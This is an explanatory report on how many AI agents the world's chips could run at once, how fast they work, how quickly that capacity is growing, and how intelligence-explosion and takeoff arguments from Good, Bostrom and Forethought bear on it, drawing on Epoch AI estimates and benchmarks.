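# How many AI agents there could be, how fast they could work, and whether the resulting growth in capability could be controlled

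## What do agent, thinking speed and capability explosion mean?

An AI agent is a running session of an AI model that plans, uses software tools and carries out a task with little human direction. Because an agent is software, a data centre can run many at once, and each can produce text and code faster than a person types. These two facts have renewed interest in an old conjecture that machines able to improve machines could set off a runaway rise in ability, called an "intelligence explosion". Researchers who take the conjecture seriously want to know how many agents the world's chips could run, how fast they would work, how much research they could do, and whether people could still steer or stop the result.

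### From a trained model to a working agent

Today's agents are built on large language models. A trained model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets those numbers. The developer's computers feed the model text, compare its predictions with the actual text, and adjust the weights to make its predictions slightly better. Later rounds reward the model for solving problems and completing tasks. Inference means running the trained model to get output.

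Models read and write in tokens, units of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. To produce an answer, the computer passes the text so far through the model's weights, gets one new token, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

Training and inference both need compute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), defines compute as the processing power and hardware needed to develop and run AI systems. Training uses a very large amount of compute, once per model. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) reports, citing The New York Times, that OpenAI used 18 quintillion calculations to train GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly an octillion (a one with 27 zeros) to train GPT-6 Astra in 2026, some fifty million times as many. Inference uses little compute per token but continues for as long as anyone uses the model.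 The chips used for training can switch to inference the day training ends.

Copying the file takes almost no resources, so hardware limits how many copies can work. The relevant measure is inference capacity, the amount of work the available hardware can do when running trained models. It can grow faster than the raw power of the chips. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents rose 4.6-fold while compute rose 2.6-fold.

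"Copy" is a slightly loose word, because a server loads the weights once and then runs many sessions side by side, so a hundred agents may share one loaded file. They count as a hundred because each has its own task and its own running text. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, written for the research group Epoch AI, accordingly define an agent as "one continuously running session of a model". Others count products instead. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Ozisik, Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agents, and a single entry could account for a million agents in Li and Bye's sense. Concurrent agents are the sessions running at the same moment. A firm with ten thousand agent licences may have three hundred agents running at noon and five at midnight.

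Within a session, an agent works in a loop. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests. Ordinary software around the model, which developers call a harness, assembles the opening text: the request, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model reads this and writes tokens, first some reasoning about where the fault might be and then a request, in a fixed format, to run the tests. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness recognises the request, runs the tests and adds the output to the end of the text. The model reads the longer text, reasons about the error message and writes a request to open a file, and the harness adds the file's contents. An edit may follow, then another test run and another failure. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a tool request, or when the session reaches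 a limit on time or money.

In this basic arrangement the model's only memory of earlier turns is the text, so it has to reread that text every turn. Servers reduce this work by keeping the intermediate results for text they have already processed. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a test of how well different chips serve agents, reports that servers could reuse stored results for more than 95% of what the agents read. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, the test replays the shape of real sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose users had agreed to share them. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) gives figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Agents used 7.3 trillion tokens, mostly for rereading, while people used 1.4 trillion. Anyone who treats total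 tokens as a measure of new thinking will therefore greatly overestimate it.

Agents can also start other agents. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes how an agent with a complex task can launch copies of itself, give each a subtask and combine the results. Each copy is a separate session, so when an agent launches three copies, four agents run at once until the copies finish.

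### Number, speed and capability

"More AI" can mean more agents, faster agents or more capable agents.

If an agent needs an hour to check a research paper for errors, it needs a hundred hours to check a journal's backlog of a hundred papers. Ten copies of the agent could finish in ten hours, and so could one agent running ten times as fast. On this job, adding copies and adding speed look almost the same, except that the fast agent delivers its first report after six minutes and the ten copies deliver theirs after an hour.

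Now swap the pile of papers for a single proof in ten steps, an hour each, where every step needs the result of the one before. Ten copies still take about ten hours, because at any moment nine of them have little to do. The fast agent takes one hour. A better model may be no quicker at either job. Its advantage is that it notices the flaw in paper 40 that the first model misses on every reading, or finds the idea for step seven, without which nobody gets to step eight. (Ten copies might help a little there, if they try different ideas and one gets lucky.)

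The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same distinctions in *Superintelligence* (2014), which names speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, compares them to a baker who bakes a cake faster, bakes more cakes or bakes better ones. The guide argues that a comparable fast system could do anything a collective can, at least as well, because a collective needs a task that divides into parallel parts, loses time to communication and can never produce a single unit as quickly as one fast worker. It considers one possible exception, the variety of knowledge in a group, but discounts it because one fast system could try varied approaches in turn.

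In practice, the three quantities partly convert into one another. An operator with a fixed stock of chips can run many sessions slowly or fewer sessions quickly. A model that writes out more reasoning before it answers often answers better, so a faster model can use its extra speed to give better answers in the same time. Bostrom thought each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two.

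Thinking speed is how fast a model produces tokens, expressed as a multiple of an assumed human rate. The multiple depends a good deal on which rate is chosen. A model that writes 100 tokens a second, or about 75 words, is 30 times as fast as someone speaking at 150 words a minute and over 100 times as fast as someone typing at 40. Working speed is how fast an agent finishes a whole task, including waiting and corrections. Faster thinking would not shorten a software test that takes ten minutes to run.

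Estimates of agent numbers usually hold some of these quantities fixed. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay, compares a hundred million AI systems to a doubling of the American workforce, but it fixes their speed and capability by assuming that each is as productive as a typical American worker. Li and Bye estimate that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, but they compare agents with human workers only by hours. By that measure, an agent that runs nonstop, or 168 hours a week, equals 4.2 full-time employees working 40 hours each, regardless of how much it gets done.

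### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Good wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", because designing machines is one of those activities. It could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still, until human intelligence was far behind.

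Most quotations stop at that phrase, including the one in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The rest of Good's sentence, quoted in an extract from Bostrom's book on Bookmate, limits the claim to a machine "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also gave a reason to hurry. He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early, as recorded in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

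Good's argument is easy to follow up to the word "explosion", but a machine's ability to design a better machine does not determine how much better the new one will be, or how long the next round will take. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could level off. Whether it would depends on the mathematics of the feedback loop. Good also assumed a machine that surpasses people at everything, but the argument only needs one that surpasses them at AI research. Forethought, a research group, starts the process at the point where AI systems can themselves design and build more capable AI systems.

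Faster hardware alone would not count as an intelligence explosion. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, treats a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as separate subjects. In the example of the ten-step proof, a model that lacks the idea for step seven would reach that step sooner on a faster chip but still be unable to complete it. Evans and colleagues object to the idea of a lone machine that improves itself. They hold that intelligence is a product of many interacting minds and has no single scale on which a machine could pass "human level", and they expect any explosion to look like a growing society of people and agents. The term "capability explosion" avoids part of that dispute because it refers to a very rapid rise in what AI systems can do, whether the work comes from one system or from millions.

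### Slow, moderate and fast takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to one chapter of Bostrom's book, sets out his three categories of takeoff: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). The categories don't cover a takeoff of several weeks. The length of a takeoff limits how people could respond. They could create new laws and institutions over decades, but in a few hours they could do almost nothing that they had not prepared in advance.

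Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. The guide's author was not convinced, and mainly doubted the argument about the period before what Bostrom called crossover, the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. Before crossover, the feedback can be tiny. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, which they could spend on the next improvement.

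The fastest band is also hard to reconcile with how developers build models today. Forethought estimated that training a new leading model takes about three months. Smaller adjustments to an existing model take much less time, and training could get faster as AI improves, but a takeoff in minutes would have to happen without full training runs of that length.

Some people measure takeoff by economic growth rather than by the ability of the machines. According to AI Impacts, a project that studies such forecasts, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual rate of around 3%, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would feel like an upheaval to anyone living through it. Two people can thus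 agree about what will happen and disagree about whether to call it slow. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, reserves the term for the rate at which the systems' intelligence changes, as distinct from visible change in the world. Sarma and colleagues note that the acceleration could happen inside AI laboratories first, so visible change could come later.

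The number and speed of agents matter because a few thousand people now do the research that advances the leading models, and copies of a model able to do the same work could number in the millions. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* describes automated research producing "millions of virtual" researchers, but warns that limits on working in parallel could delay a capability explosion even with that many.

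## How many AI agents could the world's computers run at once?

Official statistics do not count AI agents, so researchers estimate how many the world's chips could run at once if they ran nothing else. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the AI chips manufacturers ship from 2025 through 2027 could run roughly 30 to 170 million agents on frontier models, the most capable ones available, or almost 2 billion on a cheaper model (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

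Every estimate of this kind divides a stock of hardware, or its output, by the amount that one agent or worker needs. The hardware is easier to estimate than an agent's needs, which depend on which model it runs, how much text it must hold in memory and how fast it must write. Each of these factors can change the answer tenfold or more.

### From memory chips to agents

Li and Bye start with the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). AI chips need this memory, which sits right beside the processor so that data can move quickly between the two. HBM is scarce, and they treat it as the limit on how many AI chips the industry can make. They calculate how many chips the projected HBM shipments for 2025 through 2027 could equip.

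They express the total in "GB300-equivalents" because the world's AI chips differ widely. The GB300 is a recent Nvidia chip with about 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which data centres install in racks of 72. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that one GB300 does the agent work of roughly 25 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, although it performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit calculations per second as one H100. The comparison uses an index that Li (2026) built in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, which takes account of memory and the links between chips as well as calculation speed. Converting H100s to GB300-equivalents by calculation speed alone would overstate their capacity for agent work about tenfold.

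The last step is to multiply the number of chips by the number of agents each can run. AgentPerf, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how many agents a chip can run. According to NVIDIA, it replays recorded coding sessions, including their reasoning and tool use, and checks that the hardware meets set targets for writing speed and for the wait before the first token. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* restricts the measurements to periods when all the agents have been active for at least 30 seconds, so that a brief burst at the start does not inflate the result. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 sustained 57.5 agents on the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the older H200 sustained 1.4.

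Li and Bye calculate that their projected hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If each chip runs 57.5 agents, as in AgentPerf, the hardware comes to about 33 million GB300-equivalents, with some 9.5 billion gigabytes of HBM. These hardware figures are a reconstruction and would change if Li and Bye used a different benchmark for the model. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Nvidia had sold about 1.5 million GB300s and 1.9 million of the slightly older GB200s by the end of 2025, and those two products made up around 40% of the world's AI computing power. Most of the 33 million would therefore have to be made in 2026 and 2027.

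Each of the same 33 million chips would run only one to five frontier agents. Epoch AI's chart shows 30 to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, or one or two per chip. This makes frontier agents expensive to run. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* puts the full cost of a GB300 at $2.65 an hour, which is about 5 cents an hour for a DeepSeek agent and about $1.50 to $3 for a Fable 5 agent.

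Electricity could also limit the number of agents. Wccftech gives 61,400 DeepSeek agents per megawatt on GB300s, so 1.9 billion agents would draw about 31 gigawatts, roughly the output of thirty large nuclear reactors. Artificial Analysis measures only the power that the processors and their memory use, so cooling and the rest of the data centre would add to the total. Li and Bye acknowledge that slow construction could leave chips idle until there is somewhere to run them.

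### Why the number per chip varies so much

To write one token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, along with stored intermediate results for the session's text. Sessions share the weights, but each needs its own stored results. In Epoch AI's example, the trillion weights of Kimi K2.6, an open model, take up 500 gigabytes however many sessions are running. A session with around 8,500 tokens of text adds about a quarter of a gigabyte, and one with 128,000 tokens, which is ordinary for a long coding job, adds about 4 gigabytes.

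When few sessions are running, the hardware spends most of its time rereading the weights and produces little output, so adding sessions barely slows the others. In Epoch AI's idealised model of a GB200 rack, this holds up to about 870 short sessions. Beyond that, the processors are fully occupied and every extra session slows the others. If each session works with 25,000 tokens of text, the slowdown begins at 130 sessions.

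Epoch AI adjusted its model to match 111 real benchmark runs and applied it to all the GB200s and GB300s in the world at the end of 2025. It estimated that these chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000. Epoch AI assumed that users would want at least 35 tokens a second. At that speed, the chips could serve about 570 million short sessions at once or 14 million long ones, a fortyfold difference with the same chips and model.

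The lower figure is probably too pessimistic for agents because the calculation treats all the text in each request as new, when most of an agent's text is not. This is one reason tests on real agent sessions are more informative than estimates based on chip specifications.

The number of agents also depends on how fast each one must run. Nexithon Technologies describes two results for Vera Rubin, the generation of Nvidia hardware after the GB300. With 1,536 requests at once, the system generated 31.9 tokens a second for each, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. It generated 160.9 tokens a second for each when handling only five requests, so running each request five times as fast reduced the number served at once by a factor of about 300.

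The same number of agents per chip can mean very different levels of service. Nexithon Technologies reports that WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud provider, ran 512 sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight B300 chips for eight hours. That is 64 sessions per chip, close to the AgentPerf figure. When the system relied on the chips' own memory, only 44% of successful requests got their first token within five seconds. The rest of the agents held a place on the machine but were mostly waiting. With extra shared storage for text the agents had already read, the share rose to 97%. WEKA has an interest in that result, but the test does show that a count of open sessions is a poor measure of the work getting done.

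The choice of model affects Li and Bye's answer more than any of these other choices. Moving from Fable 5 to DeepSeek V4 Pro multiplies the number of agents by 30 to 60, while HBM shipments a third below the forecast would reduce it by only a third. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek V4 Pro uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for any one token, which keeps its running cost low. Epoch AI notes that little is known about the internal design of the closed frontier models, so estimates for them have to span a wide range.

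### From agents to workers

Li and Bye's main result is that frontier agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. They count each agent as 4.2 employees because it works nonstop, so the range corresponds to about 33 to 167 million agents, which Stewart rounds to 30 and 170 million. By the same conversion, the 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents would work as many hours as 8 billion employees, about the number of people alive. For comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers.

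These totals assume that every chip runs agents all the time, but developers also need chips to train models and run experiments. Li and Bye allow for this in their revenue estimate by assuming that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers, which they call conservative. They don't reduce their headline count of agents in the same way, so the last column below applies the 20% to the number of agents.

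| Model | Agents on all chips | Full-time equivalents | Agents on a fifth of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30–60 million | 130–250 million | 6–12 million |
| Frontier models, full range | 33–167 million | 140–700 million | 7–33 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion | 380 million |

A fifth may be too low, since Epoch AI estimated that 44% of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running models. But Epoch AI has also found that the leading developers do not use most of the world's AI compute, although their share is growing. Other chips may be running smaller models, or something other than language models, so we cannot assume they run frontier agents.

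Idle time would reduce the number of workers further. An agent may have to wait for a person to approve its plan, or may have no task overnight. If it works half the time, it counts as 2.1 employees. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumed much more cautiously that each AI worker has a 40-hour week, 50% utilisation and a speed of 100 tokens a second, and estimated that the whole world's computing power in March 2026 could support 6.8 million workers. It then argued that each might produce as much code and text as 10 to 100 people, making the total equivalent to 68 to 680 million people. This result is similar to Li and Bye's, but most of it comes from an assumption about speed, which Li and Bye leave out of their conversion.

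Hours also don't measure the quality of the work. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, including the two that led its capability index, and none met its standard for an employee. The 700 million figure is based only on hours, so it doesn't show that AI agents could match the labour of 700 million people.

There may not be enough paying work for so many agents either. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the compute served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Model developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold each year. So prices would fall, chips would sit idle, or demand would grow faster than it ever has. Falling prices seem likely, since Stewart reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped by about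 47% a quarter. Five months earlier, Epoch AI had instead been worried about a shortage of chips, because demand for tokens appeared to be growing faster than supply.

### Dividing a company's tokens by a worker's day

In October 2025 Epoch AI had tried a different method, starting from the amount of text that OpenAI's computers produced each day. It estimated that amount in two ways. The first was based on OpenAI's computing capacity for running models, about 480,000 H100-equivalents, which could do some 10²⁵ calculations a day. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, which implied between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second was based on usage. ChatGPT sent around 4 billion messages a day, at an assumed 4,000 tokens each, and other software using OpenAI's models added perhaps a quarter more, for a total of 20 trillion tokens. Combining the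 two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens a person uses in a workday. Because people think far more than they write, it used an estimated thinking speed of 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

This approach treats one GPT-5 token as equal to one token's worth of human thought. Epoch AI doubted that, so it also looked at software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long tasks take people and whether AI can complete them. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that would take a person an hour. At that rate, a day of human work corresponds to between 800,000 and 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output corresponds to the work of between 2.4 million and 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two approaches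 into a final estimate with a median of 7 million workers and a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

This answer depends most on how many tokens are assumed to make up a worker's day. Estimates range from 240,000 to 8 million, a factor of 33, while the two estimates of OpenAI's output overlap. Comparing computing power with that of human brains, instead of counting tokens, gives a different result. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, a very uncertain figure, OpenAI's hardware in 2025 matched only about 100,000 brains.

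Downing reports that agents mostly reread old text, so the method can also greatly overestimate the number of workers if a company's token total includes what its models read. Google has said that it serves 1.2 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI thinks this very likely includes input and that the output is closer to 130 million. At 240,000 tokens a day per worker, Google's computers would equal 430 million workers using the first figure and 47 million using the second.

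An agent of the kind Li and Bye count, writing 35 tokens a second around the clock, would produce about 3 million tokens a day. By Epoch AI's 2025 method, that equals the output of 12.6 workers if a day's work is estimated from human thinking speed, but as few as 0.4 if a day's work takes 8 million tokens. Li and Bye's estimate of 4.2 workers lies between these figures, but it compares only the hours that agents and people work, so it doesn't depend on how fast the agent writes.

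### Dividing a training run by the cost of running the model

The 2024 essay *Counting AGIs* belongs to an older family of estimates of how many copies of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) its developer could run. An AGI here is a system able to do virtually anything a human professional can. The essay divides the developer's compute by the compute one copy needs. A developer can run models on the hardware that trained them, so the size of the training run gives a fair idea of the hardware available.

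Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had already done this calculation for GPT-4. He assumed that its training took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ a second. Running a model takes about two calculations per weight for each token, and Davidson estimated that GPT-4 had 500 billion weights, so each token took about 10¹² calculations. The training hardware could therefore produce about 3 million tokens a second. Davidson counted 10 tokens a second as one human equivalent, so the hardware could run about 300,000 copies at that speed.

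Extending this to future models is harder. Under one common rule for planning training runs, a model with ten times as many weights should also train on ten times as much text. Training it then takes a hundred times as much compute, but running it takes only ten times as much per token. The number of copies that a model's training hardware can run therefore grows tenfold, which is the square root of the increase in training compute. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the more aggressive assumption that better algorithms would keep the compute needed per token roughly constant as models improved. The number of copies would then grow in proportion to training compute.

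For 2030, the two rules give estimates that differ by a factor of about 80. *Counting AGIs* used a projection in which the largest training run that year takes 1.9 × 10²⁹ calculations. If those calculations are spread over 100 days and Davidson's figures are scaled up to match, the square-root rule allows about 28 million copies, while assuming constant computation per token allows about 2.2 billion.

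Changes in hardware and model design have made parts of Davidson's method out of date. It assumes that a model uses every weight to produce every token, but Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights at a time, so each token needs far fewer calculations than the model's size suggests. The method also ignores memory, which now limits agents that have a lot of text to keep track of. The first error makes the estimated number of agents too low and the second makes it too high, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

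Its choice of hardware is still useful for some purposes. A lone developer with the first such system would initially have little compute beyond its own. If the weights leaked, or several companies reached the same point at the same time, much of the world's compute could run copies, and the number of agents would be closer to Li and Bye's estimate.

### Agents sold and agents registered

Market forecasts, such as the research firm IDC's for 2028, estimate how many agents organisations will have put to use. They are not directly comparable with Li and Bye's figure of 1.9 billion, which is also given in "agents" but measures something different.

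Suppose a company sets up an agent that runs only when an invoice arrives, for a total of ten minutes a day. A billion agents like this would average only 7 million sessions running at once, and the chips needed would depend on that average and on how far the busiest hour exceeded it. Counting each agent as one running session would overestimate demand in this case, but it can just as easily underestimate it. A software firm may register one coding agent that its engineers open in thousands of sessions every morning, some of which start further agents of their own.

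Sales figures help track adoption, but using them to estimate how many agents are running requires records of how long each agent works and how many sessions it opens. Governments do not collect these records. The MIT Media Lab, arguing for an "agentic census", points out that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks human employment but has no framework for measuring what AI agents can do or how they affect the economy.

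## How fast is the number of agents growing, and how good have past forecasts been?

The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by Li's measure, while the raw computing power of its AI chips grew 2.6-fold. If those rates continued for two more years, a stock of hardware that can run a million copies of a model today would grow to run about 21 million copies of the same model, or about 7 million if capacity grew only as fast as computing power.

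Developers keep finding ways to get a given ability from a smaller model. With those efficiency gains included, the number of agents at that level of ability could be growing more than twentyfold a year. But people are unlikely to still be running today's models in two years if better ones cost the same, and the best models have been getting larger, which limits the number of frontier agents.

### More chips, better chips and cheaper models

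Chip buyers are spending more, and each dollar buys more computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. It rose almost not at all until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300. If computing power grew 2.6-fold and each dollar bought 1.49 times as much, spending must have grown about 1.7-fold. That may be a little low, since Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026).

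Sales of AI computing power are growing more slowly than they did just after ChatGPT appeared. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It surged roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power in use has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, partly because of the 2023 surge. Recent chips make up most of the total, so if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too. Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

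Capacity for agents grew 1.8 times as much as computing power because Li's index also counts memory and the links between chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI had estimated that inference capacity was growing more slowly, at 3.4-fold a year. Its estimate used trends in calculation speed (growing 3.4-fold) and memory bandwidth (4.1-fold) but did not model the links between chips separately, which could explain some of the gap between its 3.4 and Li's 4.6.

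The largest and least certain gain comes from the models. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of performance falls 47% a quarter, which compounds to about 13-fold a year. David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, who calculated that rate, found that AI was getting cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing had and 18 times as fast as lithium batteries. Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell anywhere from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test, including 40-fold for matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions.

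Multiplying the 13-fold fall in price by the 4.6-fold growth in capacity would double-count the effect of cheaper and better-suited chips, which contribute to both numbers. Spending grew about 1.7-fold while capacity grew 4.6-fold, so each dollar of hardware ran about 2.6 times as many agents as before. Dividing 13 by 2.6 leaves a 5-fold fall in price due to the models themselves.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Running product |
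|---|---|---|
| More spending on chips | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| More calculations per dollar | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Chips better suited to agents | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Models that need less computing for the same ability | about 5 | about 23 |

This is a rough reconstruction from figures that cover different periods. The last factor also includes any change in sellers' profit margins, and it applies only if a model that matches an older one on benchmarks does equally well as an agent.

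The number of agents grows much more slowly for operators who always want the best model. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Under the square-root rule that *Counting AGIs* used, the computing needed per token would then grow about 2.2-fold a year. If capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, it would support only 2.1 times as many frontier agents each year, or about four times as many after two years instead of 21 times. Developers don't follow that rule strictly, and many now build models that use only a fraction of their weights at a time, so the number of frontier agents could well grow faster than this.

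Harder tasks also add to the cost. Epoch AI points out that they often need more steps, so a model that learns to do them writes much longer outputs. The price per token may fall every quarter while the typical job uses more tokens.

### The 25-fold estimate

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse reached a similar total in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025). They estimated that the "AI population" could grow about 25-fold a year. They multiplied a tenfold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models by 2.5-fold yearly growth in the hardware available to run them.

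The tenfold gain was calculated from prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens when OpenAI released it in late 2022. By early 2025, a faster model with a better score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04. That 500-fold fall in less than three years was rounded to tenfold a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also had a theoretical reason to expect about that rate. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these had the same effect as increasing training compute more than tenfold a year. Doubling this effective compute very roughly halves the cost of running a model at an established level of ability, so a tenfold increase should cut that cost about tenfold.

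The estimate differs from Li's because it holds ability fixed and lets the model change, while Li's 4.6 measures hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse's hardware factor of 2.5 is almost the same as Li's 2.6 for raw computing power. They did not separately account for newer chips being better suited to agents, but some of that gain would show up in the falling price.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's multiplication counts cheaper chips twice, because they help lower the price of a token and also help companies buy more hardware. Removing the 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar would reduce the figure from 25 to about 17. Prices have since fallen a little faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed, which raises the figure to about 22, so their estimate has held up well, though partly by luck.

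They thought 25 was probably too low for research work. Improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools, might triple it to 75. Developers could also use some of the gain to make models smarter instead of running more copies. But they did not expect the current rates to last. They guessed that AI research effort would grow at least 12-fold a year on average over the next decade, or at least 50-fold if AI began to speed up its own software progress. In a more conservative case, where training runs had stopped growing by the time AI matched human researchers, they assumed fivefold growth.

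The number of human researchers grows about 4% a year, so even fivefold annual growth in AI research effort would be extreme by comparison. The argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore doesn't depend much on whether the 25-fold estimate is right. But it assumes that AI research effort can substitute for human effort, and more copies of a model that can't do the research would not help.

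### What could slow the growth

Memory makers have met part of the demand for AI chips by diverting supply from phones and computers. According to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026), the market researcher IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall about 14%. AI's share can double only once more, and any further growth after that has to come from new factories or from chips that use memory more efficiently.

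Power takes longer to add than chips do. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies that want one running at the end of 2028 need to have begun by now. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, about 2.5 times as much in a little over a year. The biggest sites are therefore not yet falling far behind the general trend.

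Funding is a newer worry. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argued that the growth trends could continue to 2030, but listed a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Sentiment did change in autumn 2026. On 5 November, the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

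Much of the expansion now depends on borrowing. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, another Reuters report from that November. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one part of it could spread.

A fall in share prices makes new data centres more expensive to finance but leaves existing chips running. New data centres take two years to build, so the effect on the number of agents would mostly come in 2028 or later. So far the companies are still spending. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a rate of about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

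### A shortage of chips or a glut of agents?

In May 2026, Epoch AI warned that the world might soon run short of AI chips. Five months later, Li and Bye, also writing for Epoch AI, warned of a possible glut of agents.

The case for a shortage rested on how much the heaviest users already consumed. Google's token count and one estimate of the worldwide total had both been growing about tenfold a year, while supply grew 3.4-fold. Apple reportedly let some of its software engineers spend $300 a day on tokens. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converted into about a million output tokens per employee per day. There are about 30 million software engineers in the world, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If all these daily users consumed as much as people at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.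 Epoch AI thought the Blackwell chips in use could supply only 500 million tokens a second for requests with very long texts.

Use has kept rising since then. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use at the prices outside customers pay. This growth can't continue for long, because doubling every month for a year would mean a 4,096-fold increase, but it shows how quickly demand can rise when people have easy access to agents. Quilici and colleagues report that agents now account for most of the work in commercial inference.

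The argument for a glut is that, by Li and Bye's calculation, the chips due by the end of 2027 would have to earn far more at current prices than developers will take in, even if revenue keeps growing as fast as it has.

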